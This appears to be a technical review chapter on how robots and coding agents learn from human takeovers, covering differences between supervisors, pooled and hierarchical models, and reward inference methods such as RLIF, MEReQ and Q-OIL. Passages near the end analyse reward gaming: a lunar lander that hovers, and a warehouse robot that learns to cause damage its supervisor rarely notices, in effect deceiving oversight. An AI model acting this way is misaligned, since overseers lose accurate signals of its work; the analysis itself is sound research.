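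## How supervisors differ from one another and change over time

Takeover logs usually come from several people, but researchers often fit a model to them as if they came from one person. Teegavarapu and colleagues, for example, chose a single window and threshold for all eight participants and all three tasks, because they wanted settings that would carry over to new tasks. If the participants had different thresholds, the model treats some of the differences between them as random variation.

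### The same recordings, different takeovers

The tunnel study by Jiang and colleagues provides the clearest evidence of such differences, because all 27 participants watched the same four recordings. In three, the robot eventually got stuck in a narrow passage, at a dead end or near an obstacle. In the fourth, it failed to enter an unexplored tunnel. Participants intervened by placing a point for the robot to drive to, which stopped the recording. The researchers compared the time of each intervention with a reference time, set at ten seconds after the robot reached the place where it failed.

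They then sorted participants by the experience they reported. Eleven were novices, 11 knew something about AI or robotics but had never used this simulator, and five had substantial experience. The novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who waited until the robot was closer to failing.

Novices mostly reacted to visible signs of trouble, but one experienced participant gave the robot time to explore and stepped in only because its route was inefficient. After another tunnel, the same person thought the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had been more patient. An intermediate participant waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck, because it sometimes freed itself in that time.

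However, experience is a weak predictor of when a supervisor will step in. The paper's sums of squares imply that experience accounts for about 7% of the variation in timing and the choice of tunnel for about 30%. Most of the rest is variation between people with similar experience who watched the same tunnel, with a standard deviation of about 107 seconds.

The analysis also treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four. This makes the difference between groups look more certain than it is. Jiang and colleagues add that novices' timing varied less, but their test found no significant difference in variance. The study can't show which group intervenes more often, since each participant could step in only once per tunnel, but Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which novices issued more stop commands than experts.

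### Timing and skill can come apart

The researchers continued each simulation from the point the participant had chosen and measured how much more of the tunnel the robot explored. It explored significantly more with help from intermediate or experienced participants than on its own. Help from novices made no clear difference (p = 0.13), and some of their interventions made the robot do worse. The robot did better without help in the tunnel where it missed an unexplored passage. That mistake came late in the run, and only a few participants noticed it.

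Self-reported confidence was a poor guide to skill. Among the 19 people who answered the question, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2. An algorithm that gave more weight to confident supervisors would have favoured the novices, whose help was least useful.

In the Q-OIL study, the share of corrections that improved on the robot's action ranged from 51.8% for one participant to 69.9% for another. If each person made about 250 independent corrections, one per attempt, chance alone would produce a range of about 9 percentage points among eight equally skilled people. The observed range is about twice that, so part of it probably reflects real differences between participants.

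The difference may not be entirely due to skill. Each participant trained their own robot, and it is harder to improve on the action of a robot that is already doing well. Someone who steps in when the robot is about to recover will also score lower than someone who waits until it is in serious trouble, even if they are equally good with the controller.

### A speed profile for each driver

Schwager and colleagues give each driver a personal speed profile rather than looking for a typical driver. In their simulator study, drivers were intervening for an average of 55% of driving time with the original system and 23% with the adaptive one. Of the 43 drivers, 40 rated the adaptive system's speed profile higher, but six were less satisfied with the system overall. Some drivers disliked that it didn't explain why it was driving faster or slower than the set speed.

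The fall from 55% to 23% exaggerates how much less the drivers had to do. If a driver raised the set speed by 5 km/h, the researchers counted the whole time this setting was active as an intervention. The adaptive system kept the setting for the next drive, where it no longer counted as an intervention. Time spent pressing the pedals, a fairer comparison, fell from 22% to 12%. Every participant drove the original system first, so familiarity with the route may also have contributed to the fall.

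A personal profile can include differences that a single threshold per driver would miss. In earlier work, Schwager and colleagues found that drivers consistently intervened at particular places, such as a few curves on their commute, but not at similar places elsewhere. A driver's manual driving may not reveal these preferences either. The studies they cite reach different conclusions about whether people want an automated car to drive as they do or more defensively.

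The profile also learned from accidental interventions, which drivers found difficult to undo. Schwager and colleagues suggest changing the profile only where a driver intervenes repeatedly. This would filter out most accidental interventions, but the system would need more drives to adapt.

### Experience with software agents

Larger data sets are available for software agents, which carry out tasks such as editing code while the user watches. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use the company's programming agent, Claude Code. A *turn* is the work the agent does before it stops and waits for the user. People who had used the agent about 10 times interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

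Experienced users also more often let the agent act without asking for approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

The interruption rate can therefore double even if the user's standards stay the same. Suppose a user objects to something in 10% of turns. If the agent has to ask before each action, the user might refuse permission in half of those cases and interrupt in the other half, for an interruption rate of 5%. If the agent no longer asks, the user has to interrupt to object, and the rate rises to 10%.

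Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic notes. People who reach 750 sessions chose to keep using the agent, so they may have differed from other users from the start. To show how experience changes a person, researchers would need to follow the same users over time and compare similar tasks.

Some interruptions had little to do with mistakes. According to the model Anthropic used to classify them, in 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had received enough help to continue alone.

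*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate check with almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. These users interrupted 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they let the agent finish but then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. A language model identified these responses, so the exact share is uncertain, but letting an agent finish is clearly weak evidence of approval.

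Familiarity with the agent is different from knowledge of the task, which Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates from transcripts. When a session ran into trouble, novices at the task abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A machine that learns from corrections would get none from these novices after they gave up. The study can't show whether experts correct the agent more often, because its expertise rating partly depends on whether the user corrects it.

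### Why two people step in at different points

One supervisor might take over at the ledge when the chance of a fall, *p*, is above 0.04, and another only when it is above 0.08. The log doesn't show why they differ, but further observations could.

| What differs | Example | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Both judge the short route to be 3 points worse, but only one thinks it worth stepping in | Ask both to rate the gap, and compare the ratings at which they take over |
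| Skill | One oversteers, so they gain less by taking over | Have both control the robot from the same positions |
| Goals | One minds a fall more | Ask both to choose a route when they know *p* |
| Perception | One overestimates *p* | Display the true *p* and see if their takeovers become more alike |
| Instructions | One has orders to avoid delays | Assign instructions at random |

In the tunnel study, all participants received the same instructions and saw the same robot movements. The reasons they gave suggest that their expectations differed, because some knew that the robot often freed itself. Researchers could test this by showing novices several recoveries before they start. If novices then waited as long as experienced participants, expectations could explain the original result without a difference in patience.

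### What happens when an algorithm pools their data

Suppose the supervisors with boundaries of 0.04 and 0.08 each watch the robot cross ledges 1,000 times, with *p* spread evenly from 0 to 0.10, and each follows their own rule perfectly. The cautious supervisor takes over on 60% of crossings and the tolerant one on 20%, so the cautious supervisor makes 600 of the 800 takeovers, or 75%. A learner that copies corrections would mostly copy the cautious supervisor's, even though both supervisors watched the same number of crossings.

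| Chance of a fall, p | Cautious supervisor takes over | Tolerant supervisor takes over | Pooled takeover rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.04 | Never | Never | 0% |
| 0.04 to 0.08 | Always | Never | 50% |
| Above 0.08 | Always | Always | 100% |

Suppose an algorithm fits a single threshold and RLIF's β, the probability that a supervisor follows the rule, to the pooled data. Every threshold between 0.04 and 0.08 agrees with exactly 80% of the decisions, so the data can't identify the threshold, and the estimate of β is 0.80. The fitted model describes a supervisor who breaks their own rule 20% of the time, so it predicts takeovers on 20% of crossings with *p* below 0.04, where neither supervisor ever takes over.

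If one supervisor watches more crossings than the other, the best single threshold becomes that supervisor's boundary. It would be about 0.04 with 1,001 crossings from the cautious supervisor, and about 0.08 with 1,001 from the tolerant one. The model's acceptable level of danger would then depend on the staff rota.

### One threshold per person

The simplest remedy is to record who was supervising and fit a separate threshold to each person. If a supervisor follows their rule perfectly, the threshold lies between the highest *p* they allowed and the lowest *p* at which they took over. With *p* spread evenly from 0 to 0.10, this range is about 0.02 wide on average after 9 crossings and 0.005 after 39. Estimating the threshold takes more data if the supervisor makes slips, because a single unusual takeover no longer rules out a threshold.

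McPherson and colleagues fitted a safe set to each participant using about 40 interventions per person, but a cautious set that needed no data on the participant did at least as well. Fitting each person separately is therefore not always worth the effort.

They also give an algorithm no information about a new supervisor. If someone has watched three crossings with *p* below 0.03 and left the robot alone each time, their threshold could be anywhere above the highest of those values, and the algorithm can't use what it has learned from other people to narrow that range.

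### Sharing information between people

A *hierarchical model* gives each person their own threshold but assumes that the thresholds come from a common distribution. Suppose thresholds in the group have a mean *m* and a standard deviation τ, and the data from one person suggest a threshold *x* with a standard error *s*. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate for that person is

w·x + (1 − w)·m, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²).

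Let *m* be 0.06 and τ be 0.02. A new supervisor's first few takeovers suggest a threshold of 0.02, with a standard error of 0.02. The weight *w* is then 0.5, and the estimate is 0.04, halfway between 0.02 and the group mean of 0.06. After many more crossings, the standard error might fall to 0.005. If the data still suggest 0.02, *w* rises to 0.94 and the estimate moves to about 0.022.

The algorithm also has to estimate τ, the true spread. Part of the spread in the individual estimates is measurement error, so the algorithm has to subtract the variance due to that error. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.028 and each has a standard error of 0.02, the true spread is √(0.028² − 0.02²), or about 0.02. Varotto and colleagues take a related approach in their cruise-control models, where the limits of acceptable risk vary between drivers.

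Estimating τ precisely requires enough people as well as enough crossings. With five people, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed value even if researchers knew each person's threshold exactly, so more crossings from the same five people would not narrow it further. With 27 people, the interval would run from 0.8 to 1.4 times the observed value.

Pulling estimates for individual supervisors towards the group mean improves them on average, but it can make the estimate for an unusual supervisor worse. If only one supervisor knows that the gravel is loose, the model will at first attribute their early takeovers partly to chance.

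### Types of supervisor

A *mixture model* assumes that there are a few types of supervisor and estimates the probability that a person belongs to each type. Suppose half of all supervisors have a boundary of 0.04, half have one of 0.08, and everyone breaks their rule 5% of the time. If a new supervisor takes over at p = 0.06, the probability that their boundary is 0.04 rises from 50% to 95%. Only crossings between 0.04 and 0.08 help to identify the type, because both types usually take over above that range and usually don't below it. A takeover at 0.09, for example, would leave the probability unchanged.

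When the boundaries are also unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess of where they are. It calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type, then adjusts each type's boundaries to fit the people who probably belong to it, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. It needs several people of each type, and someone has to decide how many types to allow.

Researchers can also assign types from outside information, such as experience, but this may be unreliable, since people with similar experience differed so much in the tunnel data. A person may not belong to a single type. Baumann and colleagues sort programming sessions by whether the user corrected details, gave vague requests or changed their goal, and the same user could behave differently in the next session.

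In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) model both types of supervisor and differences between individuals. They used data from the 27 participants in the tunnel study to build simulated supervisors, with separate models for novices and experts. They assigned intermediate participants to one of these groups based on performance. Each simulated supervisor also had its own typical distance for placing the robot's points, drawn from the range in its group.

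These models describe where people send the robot but not when they decide to intervene. The robot itself requests help, using a policy trained on data that included 134 simulated exploration runs. In reported tests with simulated supervisors and with people, the policy made exploration more efficient and reduced unnecessary requests. It also gave novices more support without making experts perform worse.

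### Weighting supervisors by reliability

An algorithm can also give more weight to supervisors whose takeovers are better evidence of a mistake. A natural weight from signal detection theory is ln(H/F), where H and F are again the supervisor's takeover rates with and without an error. If the supervisor does not take over, the weight is ln((1 − H)/(1 − F)), which is negative for anyone who does better than guessing.

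| Supervisor | H | F | Weight of a takeover | Weight of leaving the robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.75 | 0.09 | 2.1 | −1.3 |
| Less reliable | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

One takeover by the more reliable supervisor counts as much as three by the less reliable one, if their judgements are independent. Suppose both watch the same recording and only the less reliable one would take over. That takeover adds 0.7, and the other supervisor's decision not to take over subtracts 1.3. The total is −0.6, which is slight evidence against an error.

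The algorithm needs a record of which episodes contained an error to calculate these weights. Without one, it can estimate reliability from how often people agree about the same recordings, but a shared misconception will then look like good judgement. For example, the tunnel study had 11 novices, who tended to step in early, and five experienced participants, who tended to wait. If they were the only supervisors, agreement alone would favour the novices.

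The weights also depend on whose standard defines an error. If the designers count a crossing as a mistake only when *p* is above 0.08, the cautious supervisor at the ledge gets less weight, which settles a disagreement about acceptable risk in the designers' favour.

Another option is to judge interventions by their results, as the help-seeking policy from the 2026 study does. It learns to predict how much exploration will follow an intervention and how much the robot could achieve alone. The policy therefore doesn't need to identify experts, but its training reward hardly distinguishes a useful intervention from an excellent one. Any measurable gain earns between 6 and 11 points, and exploring only 5 more units of area earns 10.9.

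An algorithm should weight the timing of a supervisor's takeover separately from the correction, because someone can notice trouble early and still respond poorly. It could then use a novice's takeover as a warning without copying the action that followed.

### When the same supervisor changes

Recording who supervised does not capture changes within a person. A supervisor who moves their boundary from 0.04 to 0.08 halfway through 2,000 crossings produces the same pooled table as the two supervisors above, and the change would again appear as randomness in a model with one threshold per person. Growing trust could cause such a move, but people can also change quickly. After the first tunnel, one novice in the tunnel study thought they could have intervened sooner, and in the second they stepped in as soon as they saw continued difficulty.

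An algorithm can allow for this by using only recent crossings. If the supervisor never makes a mistake, the last 20 crossings locate the boundary to within about 0.01, and the last 100 to within 0.002. But after a change, the longer window includes outdated decisions until 100 new crossings have replaced them. A model in which the threshold drifts gradually makes the same compromise, but gives older decisions less weight instead of discarding them all at once.

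The learner's progress can hide a change in the supervisor's boundary. Once the learner avoids every path with *p* above 0.04, the supervisor has no reason to take over, whether their boundary is still 0.04 or has risen to 0.08. Researchers could check for a change by occasionally showing the supervisor recordings of riskier crossings and asking when they would step in.

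## What reward, constraint or policy the learner recovers

Different algorithms can reach different results from the same supervisor, even one whose boundary never moves. Suppose one person watches the ledge robot make 1,000 crossings. The chance of a fall on the short route, *p*, is spread evenly from 0 to 0.10 across these crossings. The robot always sets off on the short route. Whenever *p* is above 0.04, the supervisor takes over at the fork and drives the long route. The log contains 600 takeovers and 400 uninterrupted crossings. The robot can measure *p* and has to learn which ledges to avoid.

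### Six objectives for one log

A learner that only copies corrections chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ ln π(a_h | s), over the steps with human control.

Every correction in this log is a turn onto the long route. A policy trained on the corrections alone would take the long route everywhere, even on ledges where the supervisor was happy with the short one. HG-DAgger avoids this only if its initial demonstrations include some crossings on the short route.

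RLIF ignores what the supervisor did after taking over and maximises

E[Σ γ^t r̃_t], where r̃_t is −1 if the supervisor takes over at step t + 1, and 0 otherwise.

The robot learns to leave the short route when *p* is above 0.04. Below 0.04, neither route leads to a takeover, so both have a value of 0. The robot may keep using the short route because it did so before, but the objective doesn't reward it for saving the 6 points.

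EIL learns a cost function with a bound, B, on the cost the supervisor will tolerate. The short route's learned cost is above B when *p* is above 0.04 and at most B otherwise. LfDI also trains its policy to keep learned costs low, but Zhu and colleagues count only the cost of the current action. A learned cost that is high beside the edge but low at the fork therefore doesn't discourage the robot from turning onto the short route.

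A fourth kind of algorithm fits a reward by likelihood. It looks for the preferences *w* that maximise

Σ ln P(ν_t | s_t, a_t, w),

where ν_t is 1 if the supervisor took over and 0 if not. If *w* is the penalty for a fall and the supervisor follows the gap rule, takeovers begin where *wp* − 6 = δ, so the estimate is (6 + δ)/0.04. That is 200 points if the algorithm assumes a threshold of 2, 150 if it assumes 0, and 100 if it assumes −2. A robot that plans with these rewards will switch to the long route at 0.03, 0.04 or 0.06. MILE also fits a likelihood, but its output is a policy.

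Some robots already have a policy that does most of what the supervisor wants. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *MEReQ*, learn only a *residual reward*, the difference between the supervisor's reward and the one behind the existing policy. They maximise

Σ ln P(ξ | r + θ·f), over the interventions ξ,

where *r* is the old reward, *f* is a list of features such as the number of falls, and θ contains their extra weights. There is no threshold in this model. If the algorithm treats the uninterrupted crossings as the supervisor's choices too, the choice changes at p = 0.04, which suggests a penalty of roughly 150. With an old penalty of 100, the residual is about −50 per fall.

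When the supervisor has only a stop button, the log contains no corrections. An algorithm can still estimate q(s, a), the probability of a stop, and use it as a constraint:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to q(s_t, a_t) ≤ κ,

where κ is the highest acceptable probability. Luo and colleagues describe a related navigation system by Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, which predicts where a user will halt the robot and avoids those states. In the version with a constraint, designers have to supply the reward *r*. With their penalty of 100 points, the ledge robot would take the short route below 0.04 because it is faster, and the long route above 0.04 because of the constraint.

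A constraint and a reward can lead to the same choice at one fork but different choices at another. Suppose the long route at a new site loses 60 points. A supervisor who counts a fall as a loss of 200 points and has a threshold of 2 would take over only above p = 0.26. The constrained robot would still refuse the short route above p = 0.04. At p = 0.10, it would take the long route and lose 60 points, although this supervisor would prefer the short route, which loses 30 on average.

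| Method | Assumption | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying corrections | Corrections are good examples | A policy for the situations people corrected | Gets into trouble, then recovers well |
| Avoiding takeovers (RLIF) | Worse actions lead to more takeovers | A policy with few takeovers | Neglects the task |
| Bounding cost (EIL) | The supervisor allows anything good enough | A set of acceptable actions | Marks the wrong steps as bad |
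| Fitting a reward by likelihood | The supervisor follows a known rule | A reward function | Mistakes beliefs or habits for preferences |
| Fitting a residual reward (MEReQ) | The old reward is right apart from a few features | A correction to the reward | Misses preferences outside those features |
| Learning a constraint from stops | A stop means the action was unacceptable | A set of forbidden actions | Ignores what a risky action would gain |

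### Three supervisors with the same boundary

At least three different supervisors could have produced the log. The first counts a fall as 200 points and has a threshold of 2. The second counts a fall as 100 and has the same threshold, but believes *p* is twice its true value. The third judges *p* correctly and also counts a fall as 100, but enjoys driving enough to give up 2 points for it, so their threshold is −2. They always drive the long route, because the ledge is too narrow to steer along by hand.

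All three supervisors take over when *p* is above 0.04, but they differ on when the robot should take the long route. The first wants it to do so when *p* is above 0.03. The third wants this only above 0.06, as would the second if they knew the true hazard. A robot that avoids takeovers switches to the long route at 0.04 for all three, so it takes slightly too much risk for the first supervisor and is too cautious for the other two.

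At this fork, the error makes the robot lose at most 2 points on any crossing, and an average of 0.1 points with the first supervisor and 0.2 with the others. The loss grows when a robot uses the inferred reward somewhere else. If the long route loses 26 points and *p* is 0.12, the first supervisor prefers the long route by 8 points and the other two prefer the short one by 4, so a robot that has inferred the wrong penalty will choose the wrong route.

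Adding ledges with a longer detour and showing the supervisor the true value of *p* would help, but more crossings at the original fork wouldn't.

| Observation | Counts a fall as 200 | Sees twice the hazard | Enjoys driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers at the original fork | Above 0.04 | Above 0.04 | Above 0.04 |
| Takeovers when the long route loses 26 points | Above 0.09 | Above 0.09 | Above 0.14 |
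| Takeovers at the original fork with *p* displayed | Above 0.04 | Above 0.08 | Above 0.04 |
| Route they would choose for the robot, knowing *p* | Long above 0.03 | Long above 0.06 | Long above 0.06 |

The same data can identify mixtures of these explanations. Let D be the extra time penalty of the long route, let *c* be the supervisor's penalty for a fall, and suppose they see the hazard as *k* times its true size. Takeovers begin at

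p = (D + δ)/(ck).

Suppose takeovers begin at *p* = 0.04 when D is 6 and at *p* = 0.09 when D is 16. Raising D by 10 points moved the boundary by 0.05, so *ck* is 10/0.05 = 200. At the first boundary, 200 × 0.04 = 8, which is 2 more than D, so δ is 2. Displaying *p* to the supervisor should make *k* equal to 1. If the boundary at the original fork, where D is 6, then moves to 0.08, *c* is 8/0.08 = 100. *k* was therefore 2 before the display, which means the supervisor had been perceiving twice the true hazard.

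This works only if the supervisor believes the display and follows the gap rule. As a check, researchers could tell the supervisor that *p* is 0.05 and ask which route the robot should take when nobody can drive it.

### Learning only the difference

Chen and colleagues tested MEReQ on a robot arm that pushes a wine bottle to a target. The existing policy pushed the bottle at any height, but the supervisor wanted it pushed near the base, where it is less likely to tip. A learner that inferred the whole reward from interventions would also have to relearn how to reach the target.

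The method needs the old policy but not the old reward. It assumes that the old policy was a Boltzmann chooser, so the policy's log-probabilities can stand in for the old values, as in MILE. The new policy is

π̂(a | s) ∝ exp((Q_R(s, a) + α ln π(a | s)) / α̂),

where π is the old policy, Q_R is the future residual reward after action *a*, and α and α̂ set how random the old and new policies are.

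At the fork with p = 0.04 and α = α̂ = 1, the old penalty of 100 makes the short route worth −14 and the long one −16, so the old policy takes the short route 88% of the time. If the supervisor's penalty for a fall is 200, the residual is −100 per fall, or −4 on average for the short route. The new policy then takes the short route only 12% of the time, even though the algorithm never learned the original penalty for a fall or a detour.

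To find θ, the algorithm compares the features of the interventions with the expected features of its current policy over the same number of steps. If the supervisor's corrections keep the arm closer to the bottom of the bottle than the policy would, the weight on closeness rises. Training stops when the two sets of features match.

This comparison can go wrong if people take over in unusual places. Chen and colleagues estimate the second set of features from complete simulated runs of the current policy. Suppose one feature is the robot's distance from the edge, which averages 1.2 metres over a normal run. The supervisor takes over at 0.5 metres and steers the robot back to 1.0 metre. The distances at these two steps add up to 1.5 metres, but the algorithm expects 2.4, twice the average. It would therefore lower the weight on distance, as if the supervisor liked being near the edge.

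An optional part of the method should reduce this error by adding data from ordinary positions. It treats the first part of each uninterrupted stretch as if the supervisor had chosen it. Chen and colleagues introduced it to learn from periods when the supervisor does not intervene, and found that it made training more stable.

The likelihood depends on what people do while in control, so it doesn't need an explicit model of when they take over. The timing of takeovers still affects which corrections enter the data and which uninterrupted steps are treated as good.

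In simulation, MEReQ needed fewer corrections on average than the other methods tested, including HG-DAgger. In the tests with people, it needed fewer corrections than two versions of ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. There were only three trials per method, and the person had instructions to correct the height of the push or to keep a simulated car in the right-hand lane. The results support the method when designers know roughly what the supervisor cares about, but not when the important feature is missing from the list of features.

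### How much a wrong model can distort the reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct inferred reward. They study demonstrations rather than takeovers. They measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true action probabilities and the assumed ones, and the reward's error as the squared distance between its true and inferred parameters.

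Hong and colleagues first prove that for any task with continuous actions, any data set and any assumed model, there could be a person whose behaviour differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error in that reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs a person who is unusually likely to choose exactly the actions in the data. These peaks in probability can be so narrow that the overall difference from the model is tiny, but they still determine which reward fits best. Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely to exist.

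Their second result gives a guarantee:

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/κ) × average model error.

It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be *strongly concave* in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least κ. (This κ is unrelated to the limit on stops.) So as a parameter rises, an action can become more likely and then less likely, but not less likely and then more likely.

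In the experiments, error in the inferred reward fell as the model of the human improved. One experiment used a lunar lander game and a policy cloned from the play of 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity. The assumed model moved in steps from a near-optimal player to the cloned policy, so it got closer to the truth by design. The reward had only one unknown, the position of the landing pad. Better models might help less reliably when a reward has many unknowns.

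The discouraging result doesn't apply directly to the timing of takeovers. A supervisor either takes over or doesn't, so the model can't have a sharp peak over a narrow range of actions. If the model error in a state is below 0.02, the assumed takeover probability there is within 0.1 of the true one. Corrections such as steering angles are continuous, so the result could apply to an algorithm that infers a reward from them.

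The conditions for the guarantee often fail for takeovers. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best, but several combinations of penalty and threshold fit the log at the fork. RLIF's rule also fails the curvature condition, because its takeover probability is flat on both sides of a sudden jump. An action's probability can even fall and then rise again as the penalty for a fall increases. A supervisor may at first stop leaving the robot alone, but at a very high penalty they may leave it alone again because they fear their own clumsiness.

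MILE's smooth rule does better, but the guarantee can be too loose to use. Suppose every crossing has p = 0.04, the takeover cost is 2, and the supervisor perceives the hazard as twice its true size. They then take over half the time. An algorithm that assumes their perception is accurate infers a penalty of 200 when the true penalty is 100. The guarantee allows an error of about 3,200 points when calculated from the curvature of the assumed rule between those two penalties.

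The actual error is much milder. A supervisor who overestimates the hazard by 10% makes the inferred penalty 10% too high. At the original fork, each point of error in the assumed threshold changes the estimate by 25 points. Small mistakes in the takeover model therefore cause moderate mistakes in this reward, which agrees with the optimistic results in Hong and colleagues' work. But more data of the same kind won't correct these mistakes.

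Hong and colleagues set aside the problem that several rewards may fit equally well, and suggest studying it together with misspecification. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both problems. Skalse and Abate also address misspecification in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

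A short calculation shows how the two problems can combine. Give each state *s* any number ψ(s), with 0 for the end of a run, and add γψ(s′) − ψ(s) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s′*. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for −ψ at the starting state. Every action in a state therefore loses the same amount, and the value gaps don't change. If the supervisor follows the gap rule, no number of takeovers can reveal ψ. (Takeovers under the level or progress rule would be affected, because those rules depend on the value of the state itself.)

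The ambiguity is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same. If the algorithm fits the reward with γ = 0.9 and the robot later plans with 0.99, the added terms no longer cancel, and the robot loses an extra 0.09ψ(s′) each time it enters state s′. If ψ is 100 at the start of the long route, this loss is 9 points, more than the 6 points of time the short route saves. The takeovers place no limit on ψ, so in principle this error could be any size.

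### Few takeovers and poor work

A robot can avoid takeovers by doing the task well or by doing very little. In Pronovost and colleagues' experiments, the lunar lander hovered because its supervisor stopped only bad landings. Under RLIF's labels, hovering forever and landing perfectly both have a value of 0.

A small change to the labels can make standing still score higher than reaching the goal. In their theory, Luo and colleagues give 1 point for each step without a takeover, instead of −1 before a takeover. They note that the difference is a constant and doesn't affect the result. This is true for the endless runs in their proof, but not if a run ends when the robot reaches the goal. Suppose the robot can reach the goal in 16 steps, and no takeover occurs whether it does so or stands still forever. With the −1 labels, both earn 0. With the 1-point labels and γ = 0.99, reaching the goal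 earns 14.9 points and standing still earns 100.

An impatient supervisor can prevent this by taking over when the robot stalls, which may partly explain why RLIF worked well on a real robot arm. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the operator took over whenever the policy seemed to be doing poorly, each run lasted at most five seconds, and training began with five imperfect demonstrations of each task. After six rounds of training, the arm inserted a peg in all 20 test trials, and after seven it unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. RLIF failed to learn with real supervisors in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, but the tasks and the amount of training were different, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

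Mistakes that the supervisor can't easily see are harder to prevent. Suppose a warehouse robot has two bad ways to move a box. Dragging it scrapes the shelf, which loses 1 point and prompts a takeover 90% of the time. Squeezing it too hard damages the contents, which loses 20 points, but the supervisor notices only 5% of the time. RLIF values dragging at −0.9 and squeezing at −0.05, so the robot learns to squeeze, which leads to fewer takeovers but worse damage. Luo and colleagues' bound doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that a large enough mistake leads to a takeover more than half the time.

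Training makes actions with fewer penalties more likely, and the penalties depend on what the supervisor notices, so the robot can learn to deceive the supervisor without intending to.

In their bottle experiment, Chen and colleagues directly compared takeovers with quality. They took policies from six methods at the point where the simulated expert was in control for at most 10% of the time, and scored each policy with the expert's true reward.

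| Method | Average reward per run |
|---|---|
| Simulated expert | −116 |
| MEReQ | −141 |
| HG-DAgger | −158 |
| MEReQ without uninterrupted steps | −185 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, from the old policy | −214 |
| Weighted copying of corrections | −228 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, from scratch | −231 |

All six policies had passed the same test on takeovers, but the worst fell short of the expert by more than four times as much as the best did. A low takeover rate is therefore a weak measure of success, but Chen and colleagues have to rely on it in their experiments with people because the true reward is unknown.

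*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compares four training systems on five real tasks, including inserting a USB plug and folding a towel. One system, HIL-SERL, relies on a human operator, while the other three also use automatic corrections.

| System | Average success | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54% |
| AutoSERL | 74% | 14% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
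| UniIntervene++ | 90% | 0.8% |

AutoSERL needed much less human help than HIL-SERL but succeeded less often. UniIntervene++ needed the least help and succeeded most often. Software did much of the rescuing, so these robots did not learn to avoid human takeovers. Still, the results show that the takeover rate measures how much people had to do rather than how well the robot worked.

UniIntervene++ checks the robot's ability separately by withdrawing automatic assistance for a while. The robot passes if it completes the task, or if it makes enough progress along a demonstrated path without straying too far from it. A robot that stalls or wanders fails, even if nobody takes over. A robot that finds a different good route could also fail. One that damages a box while following the demonstrated path would pass, so someone has to inspect the boxes to find hidden damage.

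### Penalising the learner's step or rewarding the human's

Q-OIL learns from takeovers without trying to minimise them. It adds a small bonus *b* to the reward for each step the human controls. RLIF penalises the learner's last step before the takeover, so the two methods label different parts of the log.

| Step | Action | RLIF's reward | Q-OIL's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learner turns onto short route | 0 | 0 |
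| 2 | Learner walks ahead | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | Human steps away from edge | 0 | *b* |
| 4 | Human walks ahead | 0 | *b* |
| 5 | Learner walks ahead | 0 | 0 |

RLIF and Q-OIL are sensitive to different human errors. If the supervisor takes over a second late, RLIF penalises the wrong step, but Q-OIL still rewards the correction. When the supervisor takes over on time but steers badly, RLIF penalises the right step and Q-OIL rewards a poor action.

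Teegavarapu and colleagues chose a bonus because even clumsy corrections guided the robot's exploration better than random movements would. A bonus also lets the robot try the human's way of doing a task and abandon it if another works better.

### Why Q-OIL has two critics

A *critic* is the part of a learning algorithm that estimates Q. With a single critic, the bonus would spread backwards to the actions that led to the takeover. In Q-OIL's simulated tasks, success is worth 1 point, the bonus is 0.025 per step, and γ is 0.99. A 20-step takeover would therefore add about 0.46 to the value of the actions that led to it, which is more than the 0.37 that completing the task 100 steps from now is worth. The robot could then learn to get into trouble in order to trigger a takeover.

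Q-OIL prevents this with a task critic and an optimistic critic:

Q_task(s, a) ← r + γQ_task(s′, a′),

Q_opt(s, a) ← r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′).

Here *r* is the reward for the task, and a′ is the action that the learner's policy would take next. The optimistic critic includes the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic for everything afterwards. An action by the human gains 0.025, and an action that leads to a takeover gains nothing. The policy then maximises

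E[Q_opt(s, a)] + λ E[ln π(a_h | s)],

where the second term encourages it to copy corrections, with a small weight λ of about 0.1.

Teegavarapu and colleagues illustrate the problem on a 20 × 20 grid. With one critic, the bonus spread to every state the robot visited and the robot got stuck, whereas with two critics the values increased steadily towards the goal. In simulated arm tasks, Q-OIL's success rate stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, but the single-critic version did worse as the bonus grew.

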